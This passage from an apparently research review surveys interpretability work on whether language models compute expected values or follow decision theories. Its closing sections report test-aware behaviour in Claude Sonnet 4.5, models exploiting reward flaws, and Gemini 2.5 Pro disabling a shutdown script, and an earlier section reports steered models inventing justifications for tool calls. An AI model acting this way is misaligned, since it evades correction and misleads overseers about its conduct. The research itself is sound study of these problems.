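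new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate is α, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected. Suppose an agent values going left at 2, receives no points for it, and arrives at a fruit where its best next action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the new value of going left is 3.25.

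Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found features that tracked the action values and the errors. The feature that best matched the error had a correlation of 0.58 with it. Switching off that feature made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner, while switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make it play less like one. Reversing and amplifying the error feature also weakened the traces of action values in later layers, as one would expect if the model used errors to update them. In a second task, the model had to predict another agent's moves through a grid. Switching off four error features made its predictions worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

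This is good evidence that a language model can keep something like an expected payoff for each action and use it to choose. But an agent can learn an average payoff without representing a probability. A Q-learner that played Newcomb's problem thousands of times against an accurate predictor would learn that taking one box pays far more on average, and would do so. Its choice would agree with EDT, but it might have no representation of the predictor. A model that first encounters the problem in a written description has no past payoffs to learn from.

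In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) study a "value" that is closer to a probability, namely the chance that a model's partial solution to a problem will end in a correct answer. In several small models, chiefly versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, fewer than 1% of an activation's components predicted this chance about as well as all of them did. Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 37%, but barely affected factual recall. Zeroing random components did no harm.

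The drop in accuracy shows that these components matter for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its own success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen components may overlap with those with unusually large activations. Removing such components could disrupt a calculation regardless of what they encode.

### One direction for "good" and "true"

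The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones in both Gemma and Qwen, although the researchers had trained it only on preferences between tasks. An earlier study, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025), makes this less surprising. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as one in favour of legal abortion. At a middle layer, the direction along which its activations varied most accounted for 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

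Steering along this direction also changed how the model judged the sentiment of news headlines. The steering shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The direction was almost perfectly aligned with one that separated true from false claims about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues found a stable judgment direction in all eight models they examined, which differed in architecture and size.

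Steering changed the written reasoning as well as the verdict. When the researchers steered the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". They had asked for the reasoning before the answer, so the effect of steering would have looked to a reader like an honest mistake that led to a wrong conclusion.

A shared direction complicates the search for an expected-value calculation, which has to keep an outcome's value separate from its probability in order to multiply them. Suppose a researcher increases a model's activation along this direction while it considers box B, and the model becomes more likely to take only that box. The change may have raised the value the model assigns to the million dollars, raised the probability it assigns to the box being full, or made it more likely to agree with whatever option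 it was considering.

Some of the evidence for directions of this kind may also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic researchers reported directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that steering with them influences what the model writes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same direction-finding procedure to static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. The word vectors reproduced much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded, even from stories that never name them. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate". This objection applies to the decoding evidence and doesn't affect the steering results. It is also a good reason for the text-encoder comparison that Gilg and colleagues made.

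### Risk and loss-chasing

A model's attitude to risk should show up in how it prices gambles. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent considers equally good. Someone who would accept $40 instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk-averse, since the gamble's expected value is $50. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used certainty equivalents to build steering vectors for Gemma-2-9B. These vectors changed risky choices, judgements of risk and written accounts of risky events more effectively than vectors built by the usual method of contrasting activations. According to the paper, the link between the measured attitudes and the model's activations still needs a mechanistic explanation.

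Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied models that keep betting when they should stop. Their slot machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Six models started with $100 each. With a fixed bet of $10, they went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%.

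Most of the bankruptcy risk came from being able to change the bet after losing. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it kept one stake all game, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. When the six models could change their bets, they raised the share of their money at stake by 58% on average after a loss. When the bet was fixed, the share rose by 10% automatically, because the same $10 was a larger part of what remained.

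The researchers then searched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for sparse features that predicted this behaviour. The features explained at most about 15% of the variation in loss-chasing, and almost none in an investment game. They explained somewhat more of the variation in how large a share the model bet, between 7% and 27%. Features that predicted risk-taking in one game did not predict it in the others.

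Pushing activations along the direction that best predicted bet size didn't change how much the models bet. Lee and colleagues also built a direction from the bets themselves, by subtracting the average activations in cautious rounds from those in bold ones. Adding this direction made both models bet more, and removing it lowered the average share they bet by 4 to 5 percentage points. In Gemma, the direction partly carried over between games. Seven of ten combinations moved as predicted, but the researchers had set a pass mark of eight in advance.

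So the features that best predict loss-chasing are not known to cause it. The researchers built the direction that changes bets by comparing large bets with small ones, and they chose the layers where it worked best. This direction gives some control over how boldly the model bets, but it doesn't explain why the model bets more after a loss.

### Giving in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units. On average, the model gave away 46% under a neutral prompt, 49% when described as generous, and 22% when described as selfish. The study then selected the 2,048 sparse features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

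They then copied feature activations from one condition into the other. The strongest effect came from 328 features that are more active on tasks needing several steps of reasoning. Setting these features to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt reduced giving by 10 percentage points. Doing the same with a similar number of features linked to quick, associative tasks reduced it by only 1 point.

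A steering vector made from both groups of features also worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much to hand to a partner, the vector raised the average investment from 16% to 43%, and reversing it lowered the average to 3%. The vector had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not just making the model write larger numbers. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026) used a related method to alter how traits of an assigned character, such as its sex, affect giving.

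The features might encode how much weight the model puts on the other player's payoff. If the model valued each unit the other player received at half a unit of its own, giving would be worthwhile when each unit given became four, but not when each became a quarter. Zhang and colleagues found that steering increased giving in both versions of the game, but a general push towards generous-looking answers would also do this.

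### Preferences that do not act as incentives

If fitted utilities are like human desires, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or adopting a given policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won.

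Other models, judging the entries without seeing the promised outcomes, preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models that wrote the entries were able to do better, because directly urging them to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. In some cases, they also produced worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

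Urging the models to try harder improved both sets of entries, so the models had evidently not been doing their best for either outcome. This counts against one possible explanation for why the two sets were equally good, which is that an agent that doesn't find effort burdensome should do its best for any outcome better than nothing, whether it ranks that outcome high or low. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in forced choices is not evidence that the ranking motivates a model elsewhere. The ranking may only describe how the model answers when asked to choose.

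Models can also hold relevant knowledge without acting on it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with false statements about customs in particular countries. Before a model had written anything, a probe could predict fairly well whether the model would resist the false statement. Even on customs it had described correctly without the statement, Gemma-3-12B resisted only 18% of the time. Blocking the statement inside the network raised the figure to 86%, so the model still had the correct knowledge but the statement had overridden it. Similarly, a model could have a sound estimate of how closely its copy's choice will match its own and still follow a misleading similarity score in the prompt.

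### Does any model multiply a value by a probability?

None of these studies shows a model multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability and comparing the results. The preference vector and the dictator-game features are directions that correlate with choices and can be used to shift them. The action values in Llama 3 70B are closer to expected values, but the model learned them from rewards that always followed the same choices. Several studies found a signal that predicts behaviour well, but changing the signal has little effect on behaviour.

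Steering is poor evidence of multiplication because it usually adds the same amount whatever the stakes. In an expected-value calculation, the effect of a change in probability depends on the size of the prize:

| Prize | Expected value at p = 0.2 | Expected value at p = 0.7 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $70 | $50 |
| $400 | $80 | $280 | $200 |

Suppose a model is offered two gambles, each with a 0.2 chance of winning, and one prize is four times as large as the other. A researcher then replaces the model's representation of 0.2 with its representation of 0.7. If the model multiplies probability by prize, the sure amount it would accept instead of the gamble should rise four times as much for the larger prize. If it adds separate contributions from the probability and the prize, the rise should be about the same for both gambles.

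Even this test needs gambles with two possible prizes as well as gambles with one. When there is only one prize, a model could add the logarithms of the probability and the prize instead of multiplying the two, and it would rank the gambles in the same order. This shortcut fails when a gamble has two possible prizes, as two-boxing does, because the model must then add two products.

The best description of such a calculation in strong models comes from behaviour. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout to diagnose patients from clinical data. In a separate conversation, they asked each model for the probability p that the patient was ill. They then worked out which costs for a false alarm and a missed illness would best explain the model's diagnoses. Leaving aside the option of deferring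 the decision, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose illness when:

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of missed illness)

If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold probability for diagnosing it is 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with such a rule. All of the models struggled to state the relative severity of the two errors implied by their decisions, and to adopt a different one when the prompt specified it.

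DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout are open-weight models, so a researcher could look for p in their activations, swap it between patients, and see whether the diagnosis changes at the threshold implied by the fitted costs. A positive result would be the first direct evidence of an expected-value calculation inside a language model. It would not show which decision theory the model follows. The diagnosis neither affects whether the patient is ill nor gives the model new evidence about it, so CDT and EDT use the same probability.

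## What has been found inside models that face strategic choices?

In a strategic problem, the result depends on what another agent does as well as on the model's own choice, so the model has to work out what that agent is like before it can compare its options. Researchers have now traced this process in a model's reasoning, though in a game where CDT and EDT agree. The experiments on Newcomb's problem push models towards one answer without tracing how they reach it.

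### A repeated prisoner's dilemma, sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tracks how a model represents its opponent while the model reasons. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters and learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger model. It played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got 0.

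The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. Three did not depend on the model's moves: always cooperate, always defect, and choose at random. Tit-for-tat cooperated in the first round and then copied the model's previous move. Grim trigger cooperated until the model first defected, and then defected for the rest of the game. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each strategy. In the prompt, the researchers told it the payoffs, what happened in the last ten rounds, and that there was a 70% chance of another round, but not the name of the game or the opponent's strategy.

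Defecting is best against the three strategies that ignore the model's moves. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is best, because each move affects the next round. The expected totals are:

Always cooperating: 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10

Always defecting: 5 + 0.7 × 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3

The model's own move causes the benefit of cooperating, so CDT recommends cooperating, as EDT and FDT do. The game can show how a model uses its view of an opponent, but not which decision theory the model follows.

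To track that view, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer a multiple-choice question about either which strategy the opponent was using or which move to play. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. This method is much like the early-answering test of faithfulness, and it measures the model's output without probing its intermediate layers.

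In round 14 of one game against the opponent that always cooperates, the model spent its first ten sentences repeating the prompt. Its probability for the right strategy rose above chance around sentence 11, where it noted how consistently the opponent had cooperated. That probability fluctuated as the model rechecked the history, then settled around sentence 34. Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting jumped and stayed high.

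Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for every later sentence. Neighbouring sentences always affect each other more than distant ones, so they counted a link only if the effect was at least eight times the average for that distance. Removing the eleventh sentence affected the later sentences in which the model settled on its view of the opponent, so the written reasoning contributed to that view.

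### Belief before action

Across the 250 games, the model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. The belief stopped changing at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against the opponent that always defects, and 40% against the one that always cooperates. The median was 67% against the random player, 82% against grim trigger and 88% against tit-for-tat. The move stopped changing at a median of 98%.

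The researchers also tested whether recent changes in one readout help predict the next change in the other. Changes in belief predicted changes in action better than the reverse, against every opponent and at every time lag they tried. The difference was largest for the two opponents that were easiest to identify.

This is evidence about order, and the order could come from how the model writes. The model typically reviews the history, forms a hypothesis about the opponent and then works out the expected payoffs. A person who read the same text and answered both questions after each sentence would probably also make up their mind about the opponent first. The 98% figure marks only the point where the answer stopped changing. In the fourteenth-round example, the model was already leaning heavily towards defection well before the end.

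### How reasoning made play worse against tit-for-tat

The forced answers before any reasoning provide a baseline for how much the reasoning helped:

| Opponent | Best move | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Probability of best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 0.017 → 0.878 | 0.271 → 0.833 |
| Always defects | Defect | 0.906 → 0.960 | 0.342 → 0.936 |
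| Random | Defect | 0.000 → 0.261 | 0.320 → 0.868 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until it starts defecting, then defect | 0.097 → 0.207 | 0.407 → 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.493 → 0.514 | 0.713 → 0.352 |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four opponents but halved its probability of choosing the best move against tit-for-tat. The figures suggest that much of this came from a single shift from cooperating towards defecting. Before reasoning, the model cooperated with a probability between 0.66 and 0.73 against every opponent with a fixed best move. Cooperating is the best move against tit-for-tat, so the model's high initial score there was partly luck. After reasoning, it leaned towards defecting against all of these opponents, though less strongly against tit-for-tat.

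The rest of the decline is related to how the model interpreted the history. After it defected a few times, tit-for-tat defected back, and the record filled with mutual defections. The model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. In the tenth round of one game, it assigned tit-for-tat a probability of almost 1 until it returned to one of its own earlier defections. Within about eight sentences, that probability fell to almost zero, and the probability of defecting began to rise.

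In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the readout ended on the wrong opponent, it had picked the right one earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as the model retracting a correct belief and then committing to a wrong one too soon. The percentage is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a readout that swings between five options over dozens of sentences will often pass through the right one. They also point out that ten rounds of history can fit several strategies equally well, so a low probability for the true one isn't always a mistake. But cooperating once would have helped the model tell tit-for-tat from constant defection, while losing it one point.

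The model did not always need a correct belief about its opponent to choose the best move. It rarely identified the random player, but it usually made the best move against it, which was to defect, because it also tends to defect when unsure. A researcher who saw only its moves might conclude that it had identified this opponent.

### Words the model had not written

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then applied the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. In the seventeenth round of a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in the lens about 3% of the way through the model's reasoning, 605 tokens before the model wrote "exploit". The model then wrote that its opponent might be exploiting or punishing it, dropped its correct guess that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, and defected.

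The 605-token lead comes from that one round. For all 250 games, the researchers recorded the lens's top 20 words at every token and counted how often words from seven families appeared. Words about punishment were more common against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the random player than against the two opponents that never vary. Another family consisted of "selfish", "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", and in 96.9% of rounds the lens showed a word from this family that the model never wrote.

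Tirapongprasert and colleagues read this as an unspoken fear of being taken advantage of. But "sucker" may only show that the model recognised the prisoner's dilemma, since game theorists call the payoff for cooperating with a defector the "sucker" payoff. "Exploit" is also ambiguous. It appeared more often against the opponent that always cooperates than against the one that always defects, as one would expect if the model was thinking about exploiting the other player. Loosely associated words also have many chances to appear among the top 20 words at each of several thousand tokens.

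An intervention could help decide between these interpretations, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues read the activations without altering them. For future work, they suggest removing the word families from the residual stream at the point where the belief settles. If the model then stopped defecting against tit-for-tat, the representation of exploitation would be part of the cause of the defection.

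### Decisions that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think*, a study of tool use, found nearly the opposite order. It examines how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside function, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict the eventual decision.

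Before a model had written any reasoning, the best probes could already predict whether it would call a tool. They scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of those four combinations. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

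To test whether this signal affects the models' decisions, the researchers averaged the activations before tool calls, subtracted the average for cases without a call, and used the difference as a steering vector. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the steering direction. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed no decisions.

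The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available function changed the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume set to 100, and called the function. On one test set, the researchers steered Qwen towards tool calls, and two other language models classified the reversed decisions. The two models agreed on 58 decisions, and in 53 of these they classified Qwen as having invented facts or intentions to support the call.

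These results show that the direction influences the decision, but they are weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons. The researchers computed the vector from activations at the end of the prompt but added it throughout the prompt and the reasoning, so it may have had its effect at any point. In Qwen, the strongest steering also reversed more decisions when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, for example 62% compared with 29%. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, leaving it out should make little difference. However, the vector was added more times in longer answers, and the experiment cannot rule out that this caused the difference.

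### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Whether to call a function depends largely on whether the prompt offers one that fits the request, which a model can often recognise easily. A probe may even be detecting that fit rather than a decision. In the repeated game, the model has to compare ten rounds of history with several possible strategies to find the best move.

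The methods also differ. A forced answer shows what the model would choose if it had to stop now, while a trained probe can pick up any pattern that predicts its later choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't train a probe to predict the final move from the prompt, so their results don't rule out an early signal that a probe could detect. But the model's immediate answer was often a poor guide to its final move. Against the opponent that always cooperates, the model gave defection a probability of 0.271 before reasoning and 0.833 afterwards.

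Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, since all three are small open-weight reasoning models and two belong to the Qwen family. Neither study used the other's task, so these results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. A famous puzzle such as Newcomb's problem may resemble the tool-call task if a model recognises it and already has an answer. A new game with unfamiliar payoffs is more likely to need the reasoning.

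### Steering answers to Newcomb's problem

Researchers who study steering often test it on "one-box-tendency", a set of multiple-choice questions written by a language model. In the most common method, they pair each question with its one-boxing answer and with the opposite answer, and use the average difference in activations as the steering vector. Other methods find the main direction in which the differences vary, or train a probe to separate the two kinds of answer and steer along the probe's direction.

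Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, report how often four models chose the one-boxing answer:

| Model | No steering | Average difference | Main direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Steering usually raised the share of one-boxing answers, but one method raised it in three models and lowered it in the fourth. All the scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test questions. If so, the change from 0.42 to 0.46 amounts to two answers. Ding and colleagues say steering controls a behaviour only if, among other criteria, the model gives the intended answer an average probability of at least 0.70. The best result for one-boxing was 0.62.

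Some of the steering also damaged the models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering along the main direction for one-boxing cut the score on a reading-comprehension test from 0.56 to 0.30. A model damaged this way may change its answer to Newcomb's problem simply because it misreads the question.

Steering that works well on average can still fail on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 sets of questions and found several in which steering pushed almost half of the answers the wrong way. This was partly due to how the questions presented the options. For some behaviours, steering worked better when the intended answer was "A" than when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters when they built the vectors.

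Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets that include the one-boxing questions. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual sets. It was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. When the differences were scattered, a single direction was probably a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

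Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or examples. The vectors worked about equally well on average but often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle), so it is hard to call any one of them the model's representation of one-boxing. Braun's instructions for one-boxing also mix trust in predictors with long-term gain, neither of which is a decision theory.

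Even if a vector made a model answer "one box" every time, the answers would not show which decision rule the model was following. It could be following EDT or FDT, or the same rule as before while treating the predictor as more reliable or giving more weight to the million dollars. Comparing answers between models has the same limit. Kundu and colleagues use Newcomb-like questions to score how similar two models are, and note that two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Even high agreement would not show that the models compute their choices in the same way.

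A better test would apply the vector to other problems. A vector that made a model follow EDT should also make it pay in the termite letter, where FDT recommends refusing. It should not change the model's answers about what CDT recommends, since preferring one theory doesn't alter what another implies. Ding and colleagues checked their vectors for side effects on four tests of general ability, none of which was about decisions.

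### The same evidence and two causal questions

CDT and EDT disagree about whether a decision should take into account what an act indicates but does not cause. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, study a related skill, recognising which causal question a piece of evidence bears on. In one of their examples, two groups of schools had followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group received a treatment. The similar trends support a comparison of the groups' later sixth-grade results, but not of their ninth-grade results.

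Kong and Li wrote 49 such pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the evidence in identical words, and only the question or its context changed. They trained a linear classifier on activations from 144 other prompts to tell whether the evidence supports the claim, counts against it, leaves it open or concerns a different question. They counted a pair as solved only if the classifier labelled both prompts correctly, so a classifier that reacted only to favourable wording would solve none.

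The classifier solved 21 pairs with Qwen2.5-7B, 21 with Qwen3-8B and 18 with Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy, averaged over the three labels that occur in the pairs, was about 0.66, compared with 0.33 for always giving the same label. With Qwen2.5-7B, it still solved 21 pairs when the researchers left out all training examples of the kind of evidence they were testing. The model itself solved only 4 with its preferred answers. A second classifier, trained the same way but only on the scores the model gave to the four answers, solved 8. The activations therefore contained information that was largely missing from the answers.

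Kong and Li say that this does not show that the models use the information. Decoding the information also wouldn't show whether a model follows CDT or EDT. In Newcomb's problem, people who choose one box nearly always find it full. This is evidence that an agent who takes one box will probably find the million, but not that taking one box puts the million there. Followers of CDT and EDT can agree on both points but disagree about which of the two should guide the choice. A researcher who could decode both from a model's activations would therefore still have to swap each one and see which changes the decision.

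### Keeping track of what others believe

The clearest mechanism in this area was found using simple stories about what people know. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, uses stories like one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of such questions correctly.

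Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag for whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup beside the tag for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their tags reach the last token. Attention then matches the copies to the tags stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's tag. A second step of the same kind uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback.

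They confirmed this by swapping activations between stories. They gave the word "beer" the activations it has in a version of the story where Bob comes second, and "coffee" those it has in a version where Carla comes first. This exchanged the two words' tags without changing the words, so if the account is right, the model should now answer that Carla believes the cup contains beer. The swap worked best at layers 33 to 38 of the model's 80. When the story states that one character can see the other, a third lookback retrieves what the observed character did and updates the observer's beliefs.

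A model facing Newcomb's problem can't find the predictor's belief in the same way, because the belief is about what the model itself will do and the text doesn't contain it. But the mechanism may matter when a model compares expected values, because the model has to remember which value belongs to which act, a relation that the Jacobian lens does not display. If the model uses tags to link values to acts, a researcher could swap the tags on the values for "cooperate" and "defect". The swap should reverse the model's choice if it was comparing the two values, but not if it was giving a stock answer.

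### How close the studies come to a decision theory

All the models in these studies are well below the frontier. The most convincing intervention was on the largest model, but in a task where the model reports a belief and makes no choice. The work on one-boxing involves a choice on which CDT and EDT differ, but its intervention cannot show why the model's answer changed.

| Study | Largest model | Did the researchers alter activations? | Can it separate CDT from EDT? |
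|---|---|---|---|
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | No, they removed sentences from the text | No, the theories recommend the same moves |
| *Therefore I am. I Think* | 9 billion for steering | Yes, by steering | No, the theories do not differ over tool calls |
| Ding and colleagues | 13 billion | Yes, by steering | No, although the theories differ over the answer, it can move for other reasons |
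| Braun | 7 billion | Yes, by steering | No, for the same reason |
| Kong and Li | 8 billion | No | No, the evidence is not about the model's own choice |
| Prakash and colleagues | 70 billion | Yes, by swapping activations between stories | No, the model has no choice to make |

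## Who studies what, and why is decision theory left out?

The studies closest to a mechanistic account belong to separate lines of research. Some researchers give decision problems to frontier models and record the answers. Others examine the internals of strong models, but to study rhyming, arithmetic or hidden goals. The few who examine a model's internals while it makes strategic or economic choices mostly use much smaller models.

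### Six lines of research

| Line of research | Question | Usual evidence | Typical models | Main groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness testing | Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer? | Answers after a change to the prompt or the reasoning | From small open-weight models to frontier models | University researchers, Anthropic |
| Monitorability | Can an overseer tell what an agent is doing? | Monitors' detection and false-alarm rates | Frontier models | OpenAI, AISI, METR |
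| Laboratory interpretability | Which internal variables and steps produce an output? | Effects of changing activations | Companies' own models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Academic study of reasoning models | When does a model settle on a belief or an action? | Forced early answers, probes, steering | 4 to 14 billion parameters | Small teams, such as Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube |
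| Behavioural decision theory | What do models choose, and do they understand the theories? | Answers to DTBench and to one-off games | Frontier models and their smaller versions | Redwood Research, Oesterheld and his co-authors, Anthropic |
| Economic games studied through activations | Which internal features shift giving or betting? | Sparse features, steering | Mostly 8 or 9 billion parameters | Small teams, such as Zhang, Wang and colleagues |

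The missing study would take its question from behavioural decision theory, and its evidence and models from laboratory interpretability.

Researchers already borrow methods across these lines of work. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked a model's beliefs with forced early answers, a technique from faithfulness testing, and with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published only in July. Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a standard tool of laboratory interpretability, to study giving.

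Researchers also move between groups. The open-problems paper by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and several universities, and one of them, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, later co-wrote AISI's December study of monitorability. Anthropic works on faithfulness and interpretability and also runs DTBench on its new models, so one company has nearly everything the missing study needs.

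Web and news searches by topic, title and author up to early December 2026 found no published study that traces a decision-theoretic choice through the activations of a frontier-scale model. Such searches can miss papers that describe the problem in other words, such as "self-prediction" or "coordination", and cannot find companies' unpublished work. They also cannot show how many papers each line of research contains.

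Estimates of the number of interpretability researchers are rough. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for a podcast, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the more practical kind of interpretability. Its entry for *Other interpretability* gives the same range and the same leading names, so adding the two figures would probably count the same people twice.

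### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses problems by how much they matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track a longer-term goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

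One reason for the change is that models have become more interesting to study. They now recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training rewards, which earlier models seldom did. The other reason is disappointment with the ambitious programme, including the team's own work on it. The team says most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

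It also lists technical obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Agents sample tokens at random, call tools and hold long exchanges, which complicates the algorithm a researcher has to recover. Networks also repair themselves. When a researcher disables one component, a later one may take over its work, so the output hardly changes and the disabled component looks unimportant. Self-repair may partly explain why removing Gemma's preference vector barely affected its choices.

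The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

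Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar lesson from the team's work. The team spent the first half of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team tried them on specific tasks, they were good for finding unexpected hypotheses. But if the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering vectors worked better.

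In another of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between conflicting instructions while solving maths problems in a computer terminal. It was told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team found it expensive to apply complex internal methods to a model of this size, so it first read the chain of thought, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish the problems and shut down. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

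The team stopped there. It had explained the behaviour well enough to predict and change it, without recording any activations. It did not learn how Gemini weighed the two instructions, which a mechanistic account of the decision would describe.

### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved from trying to fully explain how networks work towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

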